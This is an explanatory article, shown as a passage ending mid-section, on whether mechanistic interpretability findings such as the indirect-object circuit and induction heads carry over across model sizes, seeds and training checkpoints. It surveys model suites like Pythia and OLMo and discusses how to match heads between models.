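# Testing Interpretability Findings Across Model Sizes and Training Checkpoints

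## Why test an interpretability finding in more than one model?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining and altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Most studies look at a single trained language model and work out which of its parts carry out some task. Other people may then cite the result as a fact about language models in general. Researchers can test whether it holds more generally by looking for the same mechanism in models that differ from the original in size, in the random choices at the start of training, or in the amount of training.

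### The parts of a language model

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score (a logit) for how likely that token is to come next. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

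An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each earlier position, then copies content mostly from the positions whose keys match the query. An MLP processes each position separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mainly route and combine information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

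For each position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream. Heads and MLPs read the current sum and add their own output to it, so after each layer

new sum = old sum + outputs of the layer's attention heads + output of the layer's MLP.

The final value is therefore the token's original numbers plus everything every component added. (This leaves out a rescaling step, which mostly reweights the contributions.) Because the parts combine by addition, a researcher can estimate how much one head contributed to an answer, or remove its contribution and run the rest of the model.

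What each head and MLP does depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that start at random values. During training, the model predicts the next token over and over on a large body of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. Two runs with the same design and text but different seeds produce different models, even if they behave much alike. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

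A behavioral claim about a model concerns only its inputs and outputs, for instance that it completes a certain kind of sentence correctly. A mechanistic claim is about which internal parts produce that behavior and how they work together. It therefore also predicts what should happen when researchers interfere with those parts, and most of the evidence in the field comes from testing these predictions.

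### Circuits, and how researchers check them

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known example. It studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The paper named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

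A simple way to do the task is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out a version of this procedure. Such a set of components, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

One way to test such a claim is ablation, removing or overwriting a component's output to see what the model loses. The crudest form sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a typical, non-zero value. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences of the same grammatical form that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs in this position, but not which name occurred twice.

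Activation patching is more pointed. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, pair the sentence above with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". A researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence, saves the output of one component, and pastes it into a run on the original sentence. The effect of the component is

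effect = logit difference in the normal run − logit difference in the patched run.

If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks a lot, the component carried information about who was giving. If the lead barely changes, the component probably contributed little to this task.

Faithfulness applies the same idea to the whole circuit. The researcher leaves the circuit alone, overwrites everything outside it, and records what share of the full model's performance remains. The circuit in GPT-2 small kept an average logit difference of about 3.10 out of 3.56, or 87%. Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance, and note that circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections. The 87% and 80% figures are not quite comparable, because Wang and colleagues overwrote only attention heads and left all the MLPs running.

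A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. More than one set of heads can therefore support the same behavior within one model. This makes it easier to imagine that a second model, trained in the same way, could split the work differently between main and backup heads.

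### Induction heads

Induction heads are probably the best candidates for a mechanism that many language models share. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token. In general, when A appears again after an earlier "A B", the head attends to B and predicts it.

The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. That head attends from each token to the one before it, so at "Lovelace" it writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head forms a query that matches this information, attends to "Lovelace", and copies that token toward the output. Barez and colleagues recount that these two heads are sufficient for the behavior in a two-layer transformer that has only attention heads. In larger models with MLPs, the mechanism is more complicated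 but rests on the same principle.

The IOI circuit also contains induction heads, but Wang and colleagues found that they play an unexpected role there. Their output marks where the repeated name first appeared, and later heads use this information to steer attention away from that name. Finding an induction head in a new model therefore doesn't show what that head contributes to a particular task.

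### The trouble with a sample of one

These tests provide evidence only about the model tested. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on the scientific study of training, that most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically do not know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium (the next size up), in a model trained from another seed, or at an earlier point in training. Biderman and colleagues add that the answer affects how a finding should be stated. If the individual neurons involved in a task vary from run to run, then "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an accident of one run, and a scientific theory would have to describe the mechanism at a level that stays the same across runs.

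Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. As in the small model, a small set of heads directly influenced the output, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested a more complex mechanism. They still defended their narrow study, comparing it to biologists' work on model organisms, where studying one species closely teaches things that hold for others.

Like interpretability researchers, medical researchers use one system to draw conclusions about another. They test a treatment in animals, which they can study freely, to learn what it will do in people, whom they cannot study freely. In both fields, the inference can fail for reasons that the first system does not reveal, and researchers can test the inference by studying additional systems that differ from the first in known ways.

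In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A circuit found in GPT-2 is then one observation from a population of possible models, and nobody has defined that population or said what a representative sample of it would look like. Existing models are a poor substitute for such a sample because companies and research groups built most of them for their own purposes. Tigges and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine a model at the end of pre-training, the long first phase of learning from text. Developers often train deployed models further or fine-tune them for particular jobs, so a published circuit may no longer describe the model in use.

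Trott considers two reasons why researchers might not need to worry about whether findings generalize. The first is that interpretability should perhaps describe only individual models, as a doctor describes a patient. He grants that generalizability would then not matter, but thinks most researchers do want general results. The second is that automated tools may soon find circuits so quickly that researchers can analyze each new model from scratch. Trott answers that people would still need a vocabulary for how models resemble each other and differ, if only to make sense of all the results.

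For someone who must know about one particular model, analyzing it directly is better than extrapolating from others, and automation seems to strengthen the case for doing so. But direct analysis is often impractical. Tigges and colleagues used a fast, approximate method of finding circuits and still left out their two largest models, of 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because of the compute required. As long as close study takes much less compute in small models, researchers will do much of it there and will need to know how much carries over to larger ones.

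### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis, if true, would justify carrying findings over from one model to another. It holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images, proposed the hypothesis as one of three openly speculative claims.

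"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives only thin evidence that different networks learn the same features and circuits, and calls that evidence anecdotal. It reports detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in at least four kinds of vision network. Earlier work had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated, but correlated neurons can detect different features. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies, for example, would be correlated. A proper demonstration would characterize several features closely, find them in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

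How researchers should work depends a good deal on whether the universality hypothesis is true. If it holds in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues imagined that researchers could fill in a "periodic table of visual features" once and consult it for every model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compare this to anatomy in a world where every animal species had a completely unrelated body, and hardly anyone would study animals other than humans and a few domestic ones. In intermediate cases, some lessons would transfer and others would have to be learned again for each model. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a study of small networks that learn mathematical group operations, argues that if universality fails, researchers who work on small or single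 models may be wasting substantial effort, and would do better to study the models of real interest directly or to build tools that automate the work.

Later writers distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues define them, weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, while strong universality means that their internal representations converge as well. They find support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models and scales. The evidence for the strong form comes mostly from numerical measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), also reports evidence for the weak form but not for the strong one. If only the weak form holds, even a complete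 account of one model might not describe another.

Much research has proceeded without establishing whether findings from one model hold in others. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that work on attention heads in language models often implicitly assumes some universality, meaning that heads with the same attention patterns appear in different models.

### Another run, more training, a larger model

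"Does the finding generalize?" runs together three questions, and a finding can pass on one and fail on another.

To test whether a finding holds in another training run, a researcher keeps the model's design, size and data the same and changes only the seed. If the mechanism disappears, it depended on the random choices of the original run. Biderman and colleagues note that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats the details specific to one seed as noise. This test differs from rerunning an interpretability tool with a new seed on the same model, which Barez and colleagues recommend as a check on stability. Rerunning the tool shows whether the tool is reliable, but not whether a second language model would have learned the same mechanism.

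To test whether a finding holds later in training, a researcher can compare several checkpoints from one run. A head keeps its position in the model from one checkpoint to the next, so the researcher can check whether the same head still performs the same function. Researchers can't track a head by position across seeds because, as Trott explains, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one model has no special relation to the third head in another.

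Researchers can use small models as stand-ins for large ones only if findings hold at larger sizes, which is hard to test cleanly. A larger model usually has more layers and more attention heads, so its parts don't correspond one to one with those of a smaller model. It also can't begin from the same starting weights. Comparing one small model with one large model therefore changes both the size and the random start, and either could explain a difference between their circuits. To separate the two effects, researchers need models trained from several seeds at each size. Most developers don't release these, but Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, includes them for some of its smaller sizes.

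## Which model families allow the test, and what do they hold constant?

A model suite is a set of models released for comparison that share one training recipe and differ in size, seed or both. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, built the Pythia suite for this purpose. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the suite now also includes models with 14 million and 31 million.

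### What Pythia holds constant

Every Pythia model learned from the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the original eight sizes read it in the same order. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step, and

143,000 steps × 2,097,152 tokens ≈ 300 billion tokens in all.

At step 10,000, the 70M and 12B models have both been trained on the same 21 billion tokens. If only one of them has a mechanism, a difference in training data can't be the reason.

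EleutherAI also published tools that rebuild the exact batch used at any training step. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues used them to repeat the last 21 billion tokens of training from a saved checkpoint, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a test of stereotyped sentences. Because the rest of the text and its order stayed the same, the pronoun change was the likely cause.

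Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps to 143,000. The early checkpoints are useful because some parts of a model change very quickly at the start of training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into token scores. In three Pythia sizes, the matrix reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training. TinyLlama, another open model, has its first intermediate checkpoint at step 5,000, which is too late to observe this change.

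EleutherAI trained a second set of models at the eight original sizes on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. This version has only 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times. Researchers can compare the two sets to see whether a finding depends on repeated text.

Pythia's developers generally preferred consistency to performance. They used one batch size for every model, although small models normally train with smaller batches. In the first version, batch size and final learning rate had differed between sizes, so they retrained the whole suite. The new weights replaced the old ones in March 2023, two months after EleutherAI had renamed the models (the current 160M was once "125M"). Papers from around that time may describe different weights from the ones now available as Pythia.

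### Adding seeds

The original suite has one run per size and dataset. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues considered adding seeds, but estimated that 25 would cost about $10 million in compute. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine runs at each of 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. These bring the total to ten runs per size and add about 7,000 checkpoints. The new runs stop at 410M because larger models take much more compute. In the original suite, a 410M run took about 2,500 GPU-hours and a 12B run took 72,300.

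A new seed in PolyPythias changes both the starting weights and how the training code shuffles documents and packs them into sequences. If a mechanism differs between two of these runs, either change could be responsible. Finding it in all ten runs is stronger evidence than finding it in ten runs that differed only in their starting weights. Two of the ten 410M runs had spikes in their loss (the model's prediction error) and finished with unusual accuracy, so averages over seeds at that size are probably worth checking without those two runs.

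A bigger limitation is that only the weaker models have extra seeds. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, excluded every Pythia model below 410M for poor performance. Researchers can't compare the circuits for a task in models that can't do the task. This hardly matters for simple behavior such as induction, but for harder tasks, 410M may be the only size with both a usable model and several seeds.

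### What other suites offer

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are the main open alternative, with public training data and many checkpoints. The amount of text they are trained on is also much closer to current practice. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the main training stage of the 1B OLMo 2 model uses four trillion tokens. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion for the first stage of the 7B OLMo 3 model, followed by a second stage of 100 billion. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) puts the same first stage at about 10 trillion, but the lower figure fits better with an early checkpoint that had seen 34 billion tokens at step 8,000.

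Other suites vary something besides size. MultiBERTs consists of 25 runs of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) introduced the Parc models, which include a small Pythia transformer as well as Mamba and RWKV, two designs that don't use standard attention. All three were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, with six seeds each. Each run lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of a Pythia run.

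Qwen3 from Alibaba and Gemma 3 from Google, both released in 2025, cover a wide range of sizes but include no checkpoints from during training. Gemma 3 also has a matching set of sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2, which covers every model size. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers can use Gemma Scope 2 to compare features across sizes without first training their own autoencoders.

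| Suite | Sizes | Checkpoints | Runs per size | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 154 per run | 1 | Public |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 154 per run | 10, including the original | Public |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Many, plus post-trained versions | 1 main run | Public |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | 7B, 32B | Many, plus post-trained versions | 1 main run | Public |
| MultiBERTs | One size (BERT-base) | Final models; 28 intermediate checkpoints for five runs | 25 | Wikipedia and books |
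| Parc | 130M to 169M, three designs | 10 used in the study | 6 per design | Public |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | Finished models only | 1 | Not public |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Finished models only; autoencoders for every size | 1 | Not public |

None of these families includes several seeds at a size of several billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7B models that another group trained from different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public.

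Newer suites also have gaps early in training. He and colleagues looked for a suite in which they could follow the unembedding matrix around step 1,000, and rejected most candidates. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, and SmolLM3, a 3B model, has one only every 40,000 steps. They used Pythia for their main comparison and OLMo 2 7B to check their findings in another family.

OLMo 2 7B has the same number of layers and the same width as Pythia-6.9B, but the two differ in tokenizer, data, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other design details. He et al. therefore say that OLMo "is not a point on the Pythia scaling axis". A finding that holds in both models is probably fairly general. If a Pythia finding fails in OLMo, the models differ in too many ways to know why.

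Released checkpoints can also be faulty. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of 40 intermediate checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual suite, were byte-for-byte duplicates. Pythia-1B has a faulty checkpoint at step 116,000, and *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) traced the fault to what looks like a different training run. If a result changes suddenly at one checkpoint, it is worth checking the neighboring checkpoints before attributing the change to learning.

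### What changes when "only size" changes

Pythia largely holds training data constant across model sizes, but its developers' own list of settings shows that some architecture and training settings differ. Their claim that the setup removed confounding differences in architecture, data and training settings is therefore too strong. In the table below, width is the number of values in the residual stream at each position, and the last column is 300 billion tokens divided by the model's nominal size.

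| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Peak learning rate | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 48 | 0.00100 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 | 0.00060 | 1,900 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 | 0.00030 | 730 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 128 | 0.00030 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 384 | 0.00020 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.00016 | 110 |
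| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.00012 | 43 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1,440 | 0.00012 | 25 |

If the circuit for a task contains more heads in the 12B model than in the 70M model, the larger model may have learned a more elaborate algorithm, or it may divide the same algorithm among more heads simply because it has more. More layers also allow more sequential steps. An induction head, for example, needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and a deeper model has more pairs of layers where the two can form.

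Some pairs of models separate these effects better than others. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same numbers of layers and heads but differ in width, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) used the second pair and the three smallest models to study width at a fixed depth. The best-controlled comparison is probably between the 31M and 70M models, which also share a peak learning rate and have ten runs each, but they are too small to show most interesting behavior.

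Pythia-1B fits the series worst. It has fewer layers than the 410M model and fewer total heads than the 160M model. Wang, Tang and Qi excluded it from their comparisons across size because of this irregular shape, its faulty checkpoint, and its number format (it was the only model trained in bfloat16). A trend that depends on the 1B model is therefore suspect, and a single odd result from it may be only weak evidence against a trend in the other models.

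The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. Its peak is more than eight times higher in Pythia-70M than in Pythia-12B. Developers normally use lower rates for larger models, but the difference makes it harder to compare when mechanisms appear. He et al. trained three 31M models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. A higher rate made that matrix develop earlier, with little effect on the final loss. This suggests that a mechanism could appear earlier in a small Pythia model partly because of its higher learning rate. However, they trained each model once and changed the rate for only one matrix, so we can't tell how large the effect is across Pythia.

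The number of training tokens per parameter varies most of all, by a factor of about 170. A common rule of thumb is that training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. Pythia-12B is close to that, while Pythia-70M was trained on more than 200 times as much text as the rule suggests.

Wang, Tang and Qi found that training loss was lowest around step 50,000 for the 70M model and around step 76,000 for the 160M model, about a third and a half of the way through training. The 410M model's loss was still falling near the end. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw accuracy drop between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they tested except 410M. Comparing final checkpoints therefore means comparing small models whose performance has already peaked with larger ones that are still improving.

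OLMo has the same problem. The 1B and 7B OLMo 2 models were trained on similar amounts of text, so the 1B model received about 4,000 tokens per parameter and the 7B model about 570.

### Why a checkpoint is not a finished shorter run

One remedy is to compare the models at equal tokens per parameter, using an earlier checkpoint of the smaller one. Pythia-12B finished training at 25 tokens per parameter. Pythia-70M reached that ratio after 1.75 billion tokens, at about step 830, and the nearest checkpoint is step 1,000.

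The learning-rate schedule complicates comparisons between Pythia checkpoints. In every Pythia run, the rate rises for the first 1,430 steps and then falls slowly to a tenth of its peak. At step 1,000, the 70M model's rate is still rising, at about 70% of its peak, whereas Pythia-12B has finished its decay at step 143,000. A 70M run planned for only 1,000 steps would have lowered the rate by the end.

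A checkpoint from the middle of a training run tends to perform worse than the final model from a shorter run on the same number of tokens, because its learning rate is still high. Halfway through a Pythia run, for example, the rate is roughly half its peak. At a high rate, each update moves the weights a long way, partly in response to peculiarities of the latest batch. Lowering the rate lets these fluctuations average out, and the loss usually falls. If a circuit looks weak or untidy in a mid-run checkpoint, a researcher therefore can't tell whether the model needed more text or only a lower learning rate.

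Early checkpoints also pose a problem for any measurement based on output scores, including the logit difference. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", but He et al. found that Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher score. When they applied the unembedding matrix from the end of training to the same final residual stream, "are" scored higher. The earlier layers had already produced the information needed to favor "are", but the unembedding matrix at step 1,000 did not yet convert it into a higher score. A small logit difference at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the circuit is missing.

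Checkpoints remain a good way to study the order of events within one run. To learn what a smaller training budget would have produced, researchers would have to do a shorter run or continue training from a checkpoint while lowering the learning rate.

### The distance to current systems

A standard approximation for the arithmetic needed to train a transformer is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

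For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. For Pythia-12B this gives

6 × 12 billion × 300 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

The 1B OLMo 2 model took about the same amount of compute to train, because it is a twelfth of the size but was trained on 13 times as much text. The 7B OLMo 3 model took roughly 12 times as much compute.

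Developers of frontier models rarely publish training compute figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. This is one of the largest published estimates, about 25,000 times the figure for Pythia-12B. The newest models have probably used more.

Pythia-12B has about 600 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, excluding the matrices that convert tokens to and from numbers, as Pythia's developers recommend. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute differs by about the same factor. A researcher who finds a steady trend across these sizes and applies it to Grok 4 would be extending it over a much wider range than the one they measured.

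Unlike current systems, Pythia models have only gone through pre-training, so they can't show what later training does to a circuit. OLMo is much more useful for this. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and after preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For the 7B OLMo 2 model, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also used six intermediate checkpoints from the final instruction-tuned release. Researchers can use these models and checkpoints to see whether a circuit from pre-training is still there after later training.

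Many recent models also use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many MLPs, called "experts", and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Pythia has no router, so researchers can't use it to study how routing affects a mechanism. Each of its attention heads also computes its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share them. Altering a shared key affects every head in the group, which makes it harder to test one head at a time. Qwen3 includes models with both features, but it was released without the training data and training checkpoints that make Pythia useful for controlled comparisons.

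## When do two models have the same mechanism?

Suppose a researcher finds that head 3 in layer 4 of one Pythia-160M run detects repeated names, and wants to know whether a run with a different seed has the same mechanism. Head numbering is arbitrary, so the researcher has to search the second model for a counterpart, which requires a criterion for what counts as one.

### Five kinds of correspondence

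Neurophysiologists have a similar problem because brains don't match cell for cell, so they compare neurons by gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott adapts this approach to language models and proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which a finding might carry over. The claims in the last column are illustrations, not results.

| Axis | What the models have in common | Example of a claim |
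|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job, wherever they are | Both models have a head that attends to the previous token |
| Developmental | The point in training when the mechanism appears | In both models, the head appears after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | The layer, either by number or as a fraction of total depth | In both models, the head is about halfway up the stack |
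| Relational | The way components interact | In both models, the induction head reads what a previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | In both models, heads with this function occupy the same region of weight space |

Induction heads do well on four of the five criteria. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, they develop along similar lines during training, they depend by definition on previous-token heads, and they tend to sit at similar relative depths. Trott suggests that they recur because tracking earlier token sequences obviously helps predict the next token. Their definition also refers only to tokens, the units the model works with, and not to a human concept that the model may not use.

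The configurational axis is probably the hardest to test, because reordering a model's hidden units and adjusting the weights to match changes the model's position in weight space but not what it computes. Researchers would have to align two models before they could say that a head occupies "the same region" in both.

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must agree to count as doing the same thing. He compares this to evolutionary biology, where different systems often perform the same computation in different ways. Agreement on the other axes can still make it more convincing that two circuits are doing the same thing. Disagreement can also be informative, especially if it goes along with another difference between the models, such as size.

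This definition depends on what "function" means. If it means only that both models complete a sentence correctly, any two models that can do the task share a mechanism, and the claim is only about behavior. If it means that a head attends to a certain token, the induction heads in the IOI circuit count as ordinary induction heads, even though they help suppress a name instead of copying one. A useful definition has to include how a component's output affects the rest of the computation, which researchers can learn only by altering that output.

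### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which are simple and useful enough that even very small models should have them. He took nine Pythia seeds at each of 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M and ran them on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head and sentence he computed

score = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1),

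where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i,j) is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1. For each model at each of 16 checkpoints, he then kept the score of the highest-scoring head.

In all four sizes, the score began to rise around step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variance. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes.

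The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the positions had little in common beyond some tendency toward the middle layers.

Larger models also showed an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. Pythia's learning rates are unlikely to explain the earlier onset, since they should favor the smaller models. The higher peak is harder to interpret because it is the maximum over 24 heads in Pythia-14M but over 384 in Pythia-410M. The maximum over 384 heads would tend to be higher even if the heads were no more specialized on average.

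It's also possible that any two rising curves would correlate this highly. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints fall at or before step 1,000, so most of each curve is a flat stretch before the rise. Two unrelated properties that are both 0 up to step 512 and both 1 from step 1,000 on would have a correlation of exactly 1. If one of them appeared a checkpoint later, the correlation would still be 0.86.

The observed correlations therefore suggest that the heads form at about the same time, but not that they are the same in any other way. Pythia's unembedding matrix also reorganizes at about that time and might well produce a similar curve. A correlation of 0.99 would be more informative if it were compared with the correlation for a component that clearly does something else. The timing is also coarse, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Heads that formed at steps 550 and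 950 would look simultaneous.

Most importantly, Trott measured where the heads attended, not what they contributed. He acknowledges that the attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient for calling something a previous-token head. A head could consistently attend to the previous token and still write nothing that later layers use.

### Matching every head by its attention pattern

A broader approach is to look for the best match for every head, whatever it does. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, using 13 designs of small GPT-style models. Twelve designs combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and the thirteenth is GPT-2 small. They trained each design with Adam and with AdamW, which gave 26 configurations. They retrained each configuration 50 times from different seeds, except for the two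 GPT-2 small configurations, which they retrained 5 times each.

To score one head in one model, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model and a retrained copy on the same prompt. Write out the head's attention weights as one long list, do the same for a head in the same layer of the copy, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all.
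2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the copy, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other retrained copies.

In short,

stability = average over copies of (maximum over heads of (average over prompts of similarity)).

Taking the maximum solves the numbering problem, since it doesn't matter which head in the layer provides the match.

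In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and then rose again toward the last layer. The dip was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches across layers, the best match for most heads was still in the same layer or close to it, although matches for heads in the middle layers were more spread out. Layer position was therefore more consistent here than in Trott's results for previous-token heads, but the two studies asked different questions, since Trott looked for the layer with the highest-scoring head of one type and also compared models of different sizes.

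The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so any two heads agree to some extent. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token has little in common with one that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, but their cosine similarity is 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. This may partly explain the sharp drop in stability that Bali and colleagues found as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. They attribute the drop to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts.

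Heads in the early and late layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer. A high match there may only mean that the layer has many similar heads, any of which would match well. Heads in the middle layers were more distinctive, so a good match was harder to find. One could separate these effects by checking whether a head resembles its counterpart in another model more than it resembles the other heads in its own layer.

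How stable the heads were also depended on the optimizer. AdamW, which uses a form of weight decay that shrinks the weights slightly at every update, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, while prediction error barely changed. Whether two research groups get matching heads may therefore depend on a setting that neither chose with interpretability in mind. All of these models were small and trained on only 2 to 9 billion tokens, so the size of the effect could be quite different in larger runs.

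Bali and colleagues tested how much each head matters by setting its output to zero and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. In later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream was much more stable across retrainings than the heads that write to it. They used a different similarity index for the residual stream, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but it would make sense if the computation were divided differently among heads in each retrained model and the heads' combined output were still similar.

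### A function depends on the inputs used to test it

Attention patterns can also suggest that two heads share a function when they don't. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well a model distinguishes meanings by comparing its internal representations of the noun in pairs of sentences. In a model that does this well, the representations are further apart when people judge the two meanings to be less related.

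In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 increasingly attended to the deciding word as the model improved at this task. The deciding word always came directly before the noun in the original sentences, so Rivière and Trott inserted a filler phrase between them, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 now attended mainly to "of", much as an ordinary previous-token head would. When a verb settled the meaning instead, as in "swung the bat", almost entirely different heads attended to it, mostly in layer 6. Pythia-410M had several heads that still attended to the deciding word after either change.

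The ablation results were rather different. Rivière and Trott set the query and key weights of the chosen heads to zero, which prevents a head from choosing which tokens to attend to, and compared the damage with that from ablating other heads in the same layers as controls. In Pythia-14M, ablating the chosen heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the intact model's score than ablating the controls. In Pythia-410M, the effect was around 30 times smaller, and in the last layers it was mostly indistinguishable from that of ablating the controls.

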